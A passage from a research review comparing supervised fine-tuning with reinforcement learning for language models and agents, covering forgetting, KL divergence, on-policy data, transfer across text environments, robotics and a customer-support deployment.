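Both tests used only the toy task. The original network had learned to spread its guesses across five digits, so always answering 0 was an unusually large change. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test similar to the second one on language models. Models trained with SFT on answers from a GRPO run gained slightly less and forgot slightly more than models trained with GRPO itself.

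RL tends to find nearby solutions because of how it samples. If a model writes many answers and keeps only the correct ones, those answers keep their relative proportions, which gives the closest correct distribution in the digit example. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct policy, but under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses the same problem in SFT. Correct demonstrations also contain stylistic preferences, such as always writing 0 for an even digit, and in a simple one-token model, fitting these preferences can overturn older predictions.

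### On-policy data, failures and skipped prompts

Shenfeld and colleagues ran the four objectives described earlier on the chemistry questions. 1–0 REINFORCE, which uses only the model's own correct answers, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which uses another model's failures, gave results like those of SFT. The reduced forgetting therefore came from on-policy sampling rather than from learning from failures.

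Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with more models and tasks. They trained models on instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number game Countdown, then measured the average drop on the other tasks, as well as on mathematics and two safety tests. The SFT examples were correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell shows the gain on the trained task, then the drop elsewhere, in percentage points, with a negative drop meaning an improvement.

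| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

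REINFORCE here gives wrong answers a weight of zero, so it also learns only from successes. It forgot little, but it often learned much less than GRPO, and learning less makes retention easier. GRPO's results on Countdown are stronger evidence, because it gained far more than SFT and lost nothing. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

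Some of SFT's losses are probably changes in style. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero. The model may have been answering every request as if it were a Countdown puzzle.

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for RL's advantage. Its June 2026 version credits selective updates, although Shenfeld and colleagues describe the paper as crediting negative examples. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the rollouts for it earn the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer even when the question is far too hard for the model.

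Lai and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven sets of visual questions, one after another. At the end, its scores on the seven tasks were on average 10.4 points below their best with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. The SFT runs used ten times GRPO's learning rate, which could explain part of the gap. Without the KL penalty, GRPO's average accuracy was nearly the same (59.5% against 60.0%), but training became unstable and the researchers had to restart it several times.

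Selective updates alone do not seem to be enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested Self-SFT, in which the original model writes five answers to each prompt before training and then learns from the correct ones, so it also skips every prompt it fails. Yet after Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. When Lai and colleagues started RL only after removing the prompts that the model never solved, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

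The forgetting caused by Self-SFT is also hard to explain with Shenfeld and colleagues' theory. The original model's correct answers are samples from the closest correct distribution, so training on them should cause little forgetting. The forgetting probably occurs because five answers represent a distribution poorly, and repeated training fits the model to those particular answers. When Chen and colleagues had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass, SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Much of the benefit of on-policy data therefore does not require sampling at every step.

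Their measurements also weaken the case for a link between forgetting and KL divergence. Across two small models and all methods, the correlation was 0.52. After training on MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a divergence of 3.0 under Self-SFT and lost 14.0 points, while Llama-3.2-1B had a divergence of 4.1 under GRPO and lost 0.3. The models differ, but if a general law linked divergence to forgetting, the one with the higher divergence should not have lost so much less.

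### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the target distribution and $\pi_\theta$ the model. The forward divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$ and the reverse is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$. Lambert explains that they differ in which distribution supplies the samples. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it heavily penalises the model for giving low probability to outputs the target often produces. Reverse KL averages over the model's outputs and penalises those the target rarely produces.

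SFT minimises the forward divergence from the distribution of its examples. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence from

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. With Chen and colleagues' setting of $\beta = 0.05$, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Unless correct answers are extremely rare, the target is then almost exactly the original model's correct answers in their original proportions.

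Researchers usually describe forward KL as covering all the peaks of a distribution and reverse KL as settling on one, so one would expect SFT to forget less. Chen and colleagues tested this with a target distribution that has two bell-shaped peaks on a number line. The old peak, at −3, represents existing knowledge, and the new one, at 3.5, represents the new task. They measured learning as the increase in the model's overlap with the new peak and forgetting as the loss of overlap with the old one.

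A model with only one peak has to leave the old peak to reach the new one. By the time it had gained 0.9 on the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL (SFT) and 0.70 under reverse KL (RL), so SFT forgot slightly less in this case.

A language model can do many things, so a model with several peaks is more realistic. Chen and colleagues gave their model one peak near the old target and a smaller one at 0.5. Under forward KL, where all the samples came from the new target, the smaller peak first stretched towards that target. The model then took weight away from the old peak, losing 0.12 of its overlap with the old target for the same gain. Under reverse KL, the smaller peak moved to the new target and left the old peak largely intact. But reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the smaller peak was four to six units from the new target instead of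 three.

The absence of old examples may matter as much as the direction of the divergence. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a similar two-peak model that SFT on new data alone leaves no weight on the old behaviour. If old examples make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the data, the old behaviour keeps a weight of $\lambda$. The RL target in this analysis includes the old behaviour. In practice, mixing in old examples has only partly reduced forgetting. Lai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three tasks in turn and found that replaying 25% of the old data reduced forgetting under SFT from 4.4 to 2.8 points, compared with 0.4 for GRPO.

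In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) present the most direct challenge to the on-policy explanation. They used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so that they could choose the direction of the divergence and the source of the text independently. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, with Llama-3.1-8B models as teachers.

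Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, but at five times that rate it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the text came from the student or the teacher made much less difference. In a finer sweep on Countdown, the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting than the student's own. With forward KL, the student reached 71% to 73% on the new tasks at either learning rate, so at the lower rate it could learn them fully and keep its old abilities without ever training on its own text.

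However, a high learning rate does not easily explain the earlier results. Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT runs included the same low rate of $10^{-5}$. Chen and colleagues also tried it with Self-SFT, and the model forgot less but was still less accurate after ten passes than with the higher rate. A low rate may have been enough for Piskorz and colleagues because distillation trains the student on the probability of every token, while SFT trains it on only one token at each position. If so, on-policy data matters most when the training signal otherwise carries little information.

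Only a small part of off-policy text may also be responsible for the harm it causes. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines tokens where the model assigns high probability to one continuation but the SFT example contains another. These conflicts are common in SFT data but rare in the model's own outputs. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. Dynamic Fine-Tuning has a similar effect because it gives little weight to tokens with low probability under the model.

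### Looking for the features behind generalisation

KL divergence measures how much a model's outputs have changed, but not what has changed inside it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the internal changes that let RL on mathematics improve performance in other subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on Huan and colleagues' 47,000 problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT on a larger model's reasoning.

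They then trained a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the hidden states of two or more models with one shared list of features. A feature is a pattern of activity, and only a few are active at a time. For each feature, they calculated the tuned model's share of its strength. A score of 0.5 means the original and tuned models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means only the tuned model uses it.

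Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training, but SFT produced many features with scores above 0.8, whereas RL produced very few. The 50 most distinctive SFT features appeared early and mostly stayed the same. RL's top 50 changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. The researchers interpret this as continued exploration. But if few RL features differ much from the original model's, the ranking depends on small differences, and noise could reshuffle it.

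To find features that might cause generalisation, they took five non-mathematical tests and collected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the original model did not. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model at the last token and kept those that stood out on all five tests. This left 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model.

Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions. Forcing them to a high value in the original models corrected 12.5% to 56%. Both interventions also had clear effects on two tests that were not used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the necessary knowledge and that RL strengthened a small set of features that apply it.

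The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the interventions were tested only on questions that the RL model got right and the original got wrong. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the RL model's score and raise the original's. A model that has chosen a wrong answer out of four and switches to another at random will be right a third of the time. Nine of the ten gains on the five main tests were 40% or less, so many of them could come from disruption alone. Repeating the interventions on randomly chosen features, or on all the test questions, would show how much of the effect is specific to the features chosen.

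The crosscoder also covered only the middle layer of each model. SFT's learning rate was 50 times that of RL, and given what Piskorz and colleagues found, this could explain much of the difference in the number of new features.

### On-policy text with a different signal

If the benefit comes from training on the model's own text, a reward may not be necessary. On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a teacher that grades each token. In a small comparison, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports that a deliberately harsh SFT run kept 83% of the model's earlier performance, while on-policy distillation kept 95%. Both runs shifted the distribution of the model's outputs by almost the same amount, which is further evidence that the size of this shift alone does not determine forgetting. Piskorz and colleagues found no such advantage when the learning rate and divergence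 were matched. However, they found that reverse KL, the usual divergence for this method, works better on the student's own text than on the teacher's. Reverse KL was also sensitive to the learning rate, and accuracy on the new tasks ranged from 35% to 72% across learning rates and sources of text.

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as feedback on an earlier attempt. SRPO, for example, scores the model's attempts with the model's own notes in the prompt. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues that this loses part of RL's protection against forgetting. The student still generates the text, but its target at each token is the teacher's distribution, which is not the closest one that achieves the same success rate. A teacher with a hint in its prompt may give higher probability to different wording, and the student will copy that wording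 even though it doesn't improve the result. The paper proves that this adds KL divergence beyond what the improvement requires, and therefore predicts extra forgetting.

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, keep ordinary SFT and change only the examples. TMS stands for trajectory-mixed supervision and has three steps:

1. Run SFT on a teacher's answers and save ten checkpoints along the way.
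2. Have each checkpoint answer every training prompt.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model on these answers, with the teacher's answers making up a quarter of the mixture.

The answers come from an earlier run of the same model, so they are not strictly on-policy, but they should be closer than the teacher's answers to what the new copy would write. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, a target task, and on two tests of older abilities. ARC-Challenge covers school science, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several passages.

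| Training | MATH | ARC-Challenge | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 80.5 | 53.6 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 80.3 | 42.7 | 24.1 |
| SFT on the original model's answers | 77.4 | 51.8 | 33.1 |
| SFT on the final checkpoint's answers | 79.6 | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| TMS | 81.1 | 79.2 | 51.7 |
| GRPO | 81.5 | 80.2 | 53.1 |

TMS came close to GRPO on all three tests without scoring any of the checkpoints' answers. Khan and colleagues call it reward-free, although they had already filtered the teacher's answers for correctness. It is also hard to explain why a mixture of answers from across the run caused almost no forgetting, when answers from either the original model or the final checkpoint alone caused severe forgetting. The mixture may help because it contains several solutions to each problem, but the difference in forgetting is large enough to need an independent replication.

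### Keeping old abilities and learning a rule

In Shi and colleagues' study, SFT's forgetting accounts for most of RL's lead with one of the two models. On the five non-mathematical tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.7% before training, 55.6% after RL and 40.8% after SFT. RL's 14.8-point lead therefore combines a 12.9-point loss from SFT with a 1.9-point gain from RL. With Qwen3-4B-Base, RL gained 9.9 points, mostly on one five-option test where the model had scored 20% before training, no better than guessing.

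A model can also keep its old abilities by learning less. On questions about medical images, the score of Lai and colleagues' model rose from 21.8% to 41.3% with GRPO and to 62.2% with SFT. GRPO led to less forgetting across the seven tasks, but its gain on this one was about half that of SFT.

Staying close to the original model does not guarantee that the model learns the right rule. In the card game, a policy that reads the rule and one that ignores it can have the same KL divergence from the original model on the training prompts, in which case preferring the closest policy does not favour either one. Only a test with a new rule, such as one that changes the value of a king, can reveal the difference, so old benchmarks may not show it.

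Piskorz and colleagues measured forgetting and generalisation in the same experiments. Training on the student's own text gave no consistent advantage in forgetting, but it improved performance on harder versions of Countdown under both forward and reverse KL. On-policy data can therefore help a model extend a skill without helping it keep its old ones. The advantage on Countdown did not reliably last after a further round of RL.

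## Agents and robots in unfamiliar environments

On-policy training improved performance on harder versions of Countdown, but the game stayed the same. An agent that moves to a new environment usually faces unfamiliar observations, a different set of actions and facts its training never covered. It also acts over many turns, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

### An early result in favour of imitation

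The older evidence favoured imitation. In *Learning to Generalize for Sequential Decision Making*, Yin, Weischedel and May (2020) trained agents to play text adventure games, in which the player reads a description of a room and chooses a command such as "take the knife". They first used RL to train a small network, the teacher, for 10 million steps on 3,960 cooking games. For each available command, the teacher predicted a Q-value, the total reward that would follow from choosing it. They then trained student models on records of the teacher's play and Q-values. Some of the students used BERT, a language model pre-trained on ordinary English text. Training BERT directly by RL would have taken more than two years on their hardware, compared with about three weeks for the small network.

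In the tests, the agents played new cooking games and also treasure hunts, which have different goals, objects and commands. The scores are percentages of the available points.

| Agent | New cooking games | Treasure hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 14 | 16 |
| RL teacher | 70 | 33 |
| Student with the teacher's architecture | 67 | 46 |
| BERT student, fitted to the Q-values | 77 | 57 |

The best student, which learned the teacher's estimate of how good every command was, beat the teacher by 24 points in the unfamiliar genre. Another BERT student learned only to pick the teacher's top-ranked command, which is the closest equivalent to SFT, and it did not beat the teacher on treasure hunts. Pre-training also helped, since the same architecture without it scored 69% on the cooking games instead of 77%.

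The student with the teacher's architecture had low confidence in its choices, so it tried more commands at random. This helped it on treasure hunts, where a wrong command cannot lose the game.

The teacher had no pre-training, so the study mainly shows the advantage of starting with a language model. RL on language models now has the same advantage.

### Large gains where agents train, small gains elsewhere

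Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how far RL transfers when the agent is a language model from the start. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop and ALFWorld, the simulated shop and household; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items from Minecraft; and BabyAI, where it moves around a grid of rooms. The table gives the 7B model's scores as percentages, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

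| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. Training on ALFWorld added 65.4 points there and 3.1 elsewhere. Training on BabyAI added 21.8 points there but lowered the average elsewhere by 3.2. The 3B model's average gain in new environments was almost the same, at 3.3 points.

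Transfer was strongest between environments that needed the same skill. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the original model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained model searched for the key details. But training in other environments hardly helped with SearchQA. An agent trained on ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search and getting the same results, whereas one trained on SearchQA made its queries more specific.

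Almost all the harm from training on BabyAI appeared on WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. They say the agent came to depend on the list and could not choose valid actions without it. If so, RL had taught the model to rely on a fixed feature of its training, much as SFT on frozen prompts taught models to ignore the rule in the card game. This explanation is incomplete, because TextCraft and ALFWorld also lack such a list, yet the same agent improved slightly on both. The 3B model's WebShop score also rose after training on BabyAI, from 15.3% to 28.4%.

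The study shows that RL in a single environment transfers only weakly. It did not compare RL with SFT, and SFT on the same tasks might have transferred better or worse.

### Harder tasks and several environments

RL transferred much better to harder tasks within the same environment. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones according to how well the 7B model did before training. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the model's success on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached by training on the hard tasks. In ALFWorld, training on easy tasks raised success on hard ones from 21.4% to 89.7%. The gain was smaller in SearchQA, from 10.4% to 21.1%, perhaps because harder questions often need knowledge that the model can't gain by practising on easy ones.

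They recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones and say that this order gave the best result in most cases. In their table, it had the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

Sequential training caused little forgetting. The 7B model trained in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. Measured by final scores, performance in the first environment fell by an average of 2.0 points during the second stage. The largest drop was 9.3 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

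However, training in the first environment did not improve scores in the second. Xi and colleagues say that scores in the second environment matched or exceeded those from training there alone, but in their detailed results they were higher in only five of the 20 pairs and averaged 2.3 points lower.

The training order also affected performance in environments that were in neither stage. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA led to a TextCraft score of 40.6%, compared with 25.0% for the reverse order. The researchers think the first order works better because BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little, so the agent moves from an easier environment to a harder one.

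Training the model on a mixture of all five environments produced final scores similar to those from training on them in sequence, although the model forgot more of what it had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA during sequential training. Mixed training is an obvious way to make a broadly capable agent, but this experiment used all five environments for it and so had no unfamiliar one in which to test the agent.

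### Which training environments preserve other skills

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for features of a training environment that affect performance in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The original model almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld, so they prepared two starting versions. They gave one a short round of RL on WebShop, and the other a supervised warm-up on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld.

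The table shows results for the version with the supervised warm-up. Changes are in percentage points. The last two columns give the average length of an observation and of an attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps.

| RL environment | Change there | Average change elsewhere | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
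| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, RL lowered success in all twelve tests on other environments, whereas most of Xi and colleagues' agents improved slightly. The starting models probably explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues had just trained their starting models on two or three of the test environments, so the models had recently learned skills that they could forget. Their experiment therefore measures forgetting more than the learning of transferable skills.

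Liu and colleagues conclude that training in an environment preserves other skills better if its observations contain more information and its tasks need longer plans. Realism seems to matter less. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, harmed performance in the science laboratory less than training on ALFWorld, which resembles the laboratory much more closely.

Four environments are too few to establish either feature, as the researchers acknowledge. The step counts for SciWorld and ALFWorld differ by only 1.5, and the counts partly measure how often the starting model failed. The agent that learned most in its own environment also lost most elsewhere, so the amount of learning could explain the loss. To check, the researchers trained on Sokoban for longer, until the gain there reached 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still less than the ALFWorld agent's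 6.7.

They then changed one of the features directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the text might mention the colour of a wall or a monitor displaying a shopping page. This raised success in 11 of 15 tests on other environments and lowered it in three, with an average gain of 2.8 points. In one case, an agent scored 21.9% on ALFWorld before RL, 17.0% after RL on WebShop without the added text, and 25.8% after RL on WebShop with it.

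Liu and colleagues take this as proof that richer observations cause better generalisation. But the added text also varied from one attempt to the next, and Lin and colleagues had found that varying the prompts alone can stop a model from relying on fixed features. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph every time would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Supervised warm-up and written reasoning

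Comparing the two starting versions also shows how SFT before RL affects what the agent later forgets. Each cell gives the percentage success rate before and after RL.

| RL environment | Test environment | In the warm-up data? | Without SFT warm-up | With SFT warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
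| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

Skills covered by the SFT warm-up were retained much better through later RL. Sokoban was not in the warm-up data, and performance on it fell after RL only in the models that had the warm-up. SFT therefore seems to preserve the skills it covers but make others more likely to decline during later RL, although Sokoban is the only environment the warm-up left out and its scores were low throughout.

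The protection is surprising because the WebShop and ALFWorld examples were the model's own attempts, including the failed ones. SFT on such data cannot teach the model to perform much better, but it may make the model's existing behaviour in those environments harder to change.

Written reasoning also usually helped agents succeed in environments they had not trained in. Liu and colleagues repeated the RL runs with agents that gave their actions directly, without reasoning first. In 13 of 17 tests in other environments, these agents succeeded less often than those that reasoned. After RL on ALFWorld from the supervised starting point, the agent with reasoning scored 30.5% on WebShop and the one without it scored 1.0%. Reasoning did not always help in the training environment. The agent trained on Sokoban gained 60.7 points there without reasoning and 35.7 with it.

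This resembles the card-game result in which SFT on worked reasoning generalised to a new rule much better than SFT on answers alone. An agent can do well in a familiar environment by mapping observations directly to actions, but reasoning may help it work out what a new environment requires. However, Liu and colleagues do not report how well the starting models did without reasoning, so some of the gap may have existed before RL.

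### More tasks completed without better single steps

An agent can do better in a long task by making fewer mistakes or by recovering from more of them. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two. They trained Qwen3 models with RL on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake on a grid, writing programs, calling software tools and querying databases. In the programming task, the agent submits a program, sees which tests the program fails, and can revise it.

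To compare single steps, they collected situations from attempts by both the original model and the GRPO-trained one. They then had each model choose 16 actions in every situation. On the frozen lake, they calculated the exact value of each action, assuming perfect play afterwards. For programming, they counted how many tests each submitted program passed.

The RL model had the better average in only 42.8% of the lake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones. The researchers then created situations that followed a mistake, by making a random move that took the agent further from the goal on the lake and by having a smaller model damage the code in the programming task. After these mistakes, the RL model chose better in 65.7% of lake cases and 67.3% of programming cases. It also finished the task more often from the same position, by 51.3% to 38.6% on the lake and 38.5% to 22.9% in programming.

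A made-up example shows how an agent that makes more mistakes can still succeed more often if it is better at recovering from them. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps. Agent A makes a mistake at 10% of steps and recovers from 30% of its mistakes. Agent B makes a mistake at 12% and recovers from 80%. Each step then has a 7% chance of ruining the task for A and a 2.4% chance for B, so A succeeds in 48% of attempts and B in 78%. But recovery takes extra turns. If neither agent has a turn to spare, every mistake ruins the task, and A succeeds in 35% of attempts and B in 28%.

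Zhu and colleagues found much the same reversal when they limited the number of turns. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded, with the original 4B model first and the GRPO-trained model second.

| Task (full number of turns) | A quarter of the turns | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake (70) | 30.3 / 28.7 | 49.1 / 55.1 | 58.7 / 68.1 | 61.6 / 72.4 |
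| Programming (10) | 34.0 / 29.2 | 43.5 / 48.0 | 47.3 / 56.0 | 48.3 / 59.0 |
| Tool calls (24) | 3.0 / 2.5 | 15.6 / 17.6 | 21.2 / 27.0 | 26.4 / 30.2 |
| Database queries (10) | 23.1 / 23.1 | 28.8 / 32.2 | 31.8 / 37.4 | 33.5 / 46.0 |

Averaged over the four tasks, GRPO led by 9.5 points with all the turns and by 4.0 with half of them, but trailed by 1.7 with a quarter. Some of the lake and tool problems can't be solved in so few turns, but that doesn't explain the whole pattern, because a good enough program or database query can succeed on the first turn.

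A likely reason is that a correct program earned the same reward on the tenth turn as on the first, so training gave the agent no incentive to get it right immediately. During the programming run, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the average quality of a single submission fell by 0.10.

Zhu and colleagues therefore tried BudgetMix, which keeps the same reward but varies the number of turns allowed during training, from a tenth of the full number up. Across three RL methods and two model sizes, this improved results by an average of 7.5 points when the agent had a quarter of the turns, and did not worsen them when it had all of the turns. For an agent that cannot undo its actions, such as one that makes payments, the quality of the first attempt may matter more than the final success rate.

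Scoring each step separately may also underrate the RL agent, because the best move for a perfect player is not always the best for an agent that makes mistakes, as in Ross and Bagnell's example of the narrow cliff road. An agent that took a longer but safer path across the lake would score worse on this measure but could still reach the goal more often.

### Recovery and copying errors

These results fit the theory of compounding errors, since RL lets an agent practise recovering from its own mistakes, unlike training on flawless demonstrations. But Zhu and colleagues compared RL only with the original model, so this explanation is an inference. SFT on demonstrations that include mistakes and their corrections might teach recovery just as well. Testing a model trained this way in the same damaged positions would help show whether it does.

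Yue and colleagues found that the original model overtook the RL model on single-turn problems when both were given many attempts, but in the multi-turn tests, Zhu and colleagues' RL agents stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 128. One reason may be that small changes in the probability of each action compound over a long task. If a solution takes 20 particular actions and the model chooses each with a probability of 0.5, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At a probability of 0.8, it succeeds about once in 87. RL could therefore make a solution reachable in practice without teaching the model any new action.

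RL does not guarantee good recovery from mistakes either. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, found that RL agents often get stuck in loops, for example repeating an invalid action until they run out of steps. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld with PPO and tested it in rooms it had never seen. In 61.8% of its steps, the agent received an observation it had already received in the same attempt. After an invalid action, its next action was valid only 50.8% of the time.

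They then trained a second agent, penalising each repeated observation by one fortieth of the reward for success. After the same amount of training, it repeated observations in 36.6% of steps and followed an invalid action with a valid one 64.2% of the time. With longer training, an agent of this kind succeeded in 95.3% of attempts in familiar rooms and 94.5% in new ones. An agent trained with GiGPO, which scores individual steps, succeeded in 89.1% and 82.8% respectively. Its drop in new rooms is only eight of 128 attempts, so it could be due to chance. But in new rooms it succeeded 15 fewer times than the agent trained with the penalty.

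### Direct comparisons on robots

Robots are a natural place to look for an effect of recovering from mistakes, because small errors in movement can take a robot into situations its demonstrations don't cover. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares SFT and RL on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The simulated tests vary the scene's appearance, the objects and instructions the robot has to understand, and physical conditions such as the starting positions of the arm and objects.

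RL with PPO generalised better than SFT to new objects and instructions and to changed physical conditions. The two methods did about equally well when only the appearance of the scene changed. The advantage under changed physical conditions would be expected if a robot learns to correct itself by practising on its own attempts, but self-correction does not so easily explain the advantage with new objects and instructions. PPO also did better than GRPO on this problem, so results for one RL method may not hold for another.

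### SFT, RL and both in customer support

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT, GRPO, and SFT followed by GRPO on a working product, a customer-support agent for a company's referral programme. The agent looks up customer records and company rules, then answers the customer, asks a question or passes the conversation to a person.

The human operators whose past replies are the obvious training data could see records that the agent cannot. The expert who knows the code in the padlock game creates the same problem. An automatic check found full support in the agent's own sources for only 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in these replies, so a model that copied them would learn to state facts it had no way of knowing. The researchers rewrote the replies to keep only supported claims, but SFT on the rewritten versions still gave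 poor results. They instead trained their main SFT model on filtered attempts by GPT-5.5, a stronger model.

The GRPO reward depended mainly on whether the evidence the agent had looked up supported its claims. The reward also rose when the agent covered the operator's verified claims and fell when the agent broke the company's rules. The table gives results on 500 past conversations. GPT-5.5 judged the answers and flagged those that contained unsupported claims, distorted the evidence or broke a rule.

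| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | Answers flagged | Conversations answered | Customer's need addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 72.3% | 89.0% |
| SFT | 13.6% | 60.2% | 80.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9.4% | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| GRPO alone | 8.6% | 88.9% | 71.5% |

GRPO alone gave an unflagged answer in 81% of conversations, compared with 70% for SFT followed by GRPO and 52% for SFT alone. Starting with SFT therefore did not make GRPO's answers more reliable. The agent trained with SFT first also answered less often than the agent trained with GRPO alone, although it addressed the customer's need slightly more often. Chu and colleagues had found that RL failed without SFT because their model could not produce answers in the required format. This newer and larger model evidently did not need SFT to begin learning from rewards.

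In a nine-day trial with real customers, 84.4% of conversations with the GRPO agent and 82.2% of those with the SFT agent ended without a human operator. Human reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of the GRPO agent's conversations that they checked and 3.1% of the SFT agent's. In 800 reviewed conversations per agent, 0.6% of the GRPO agent's answers and 5.0% of the SFT agent's contained unsupported claims. The trial did not include the version trained with SFT before GRPO.

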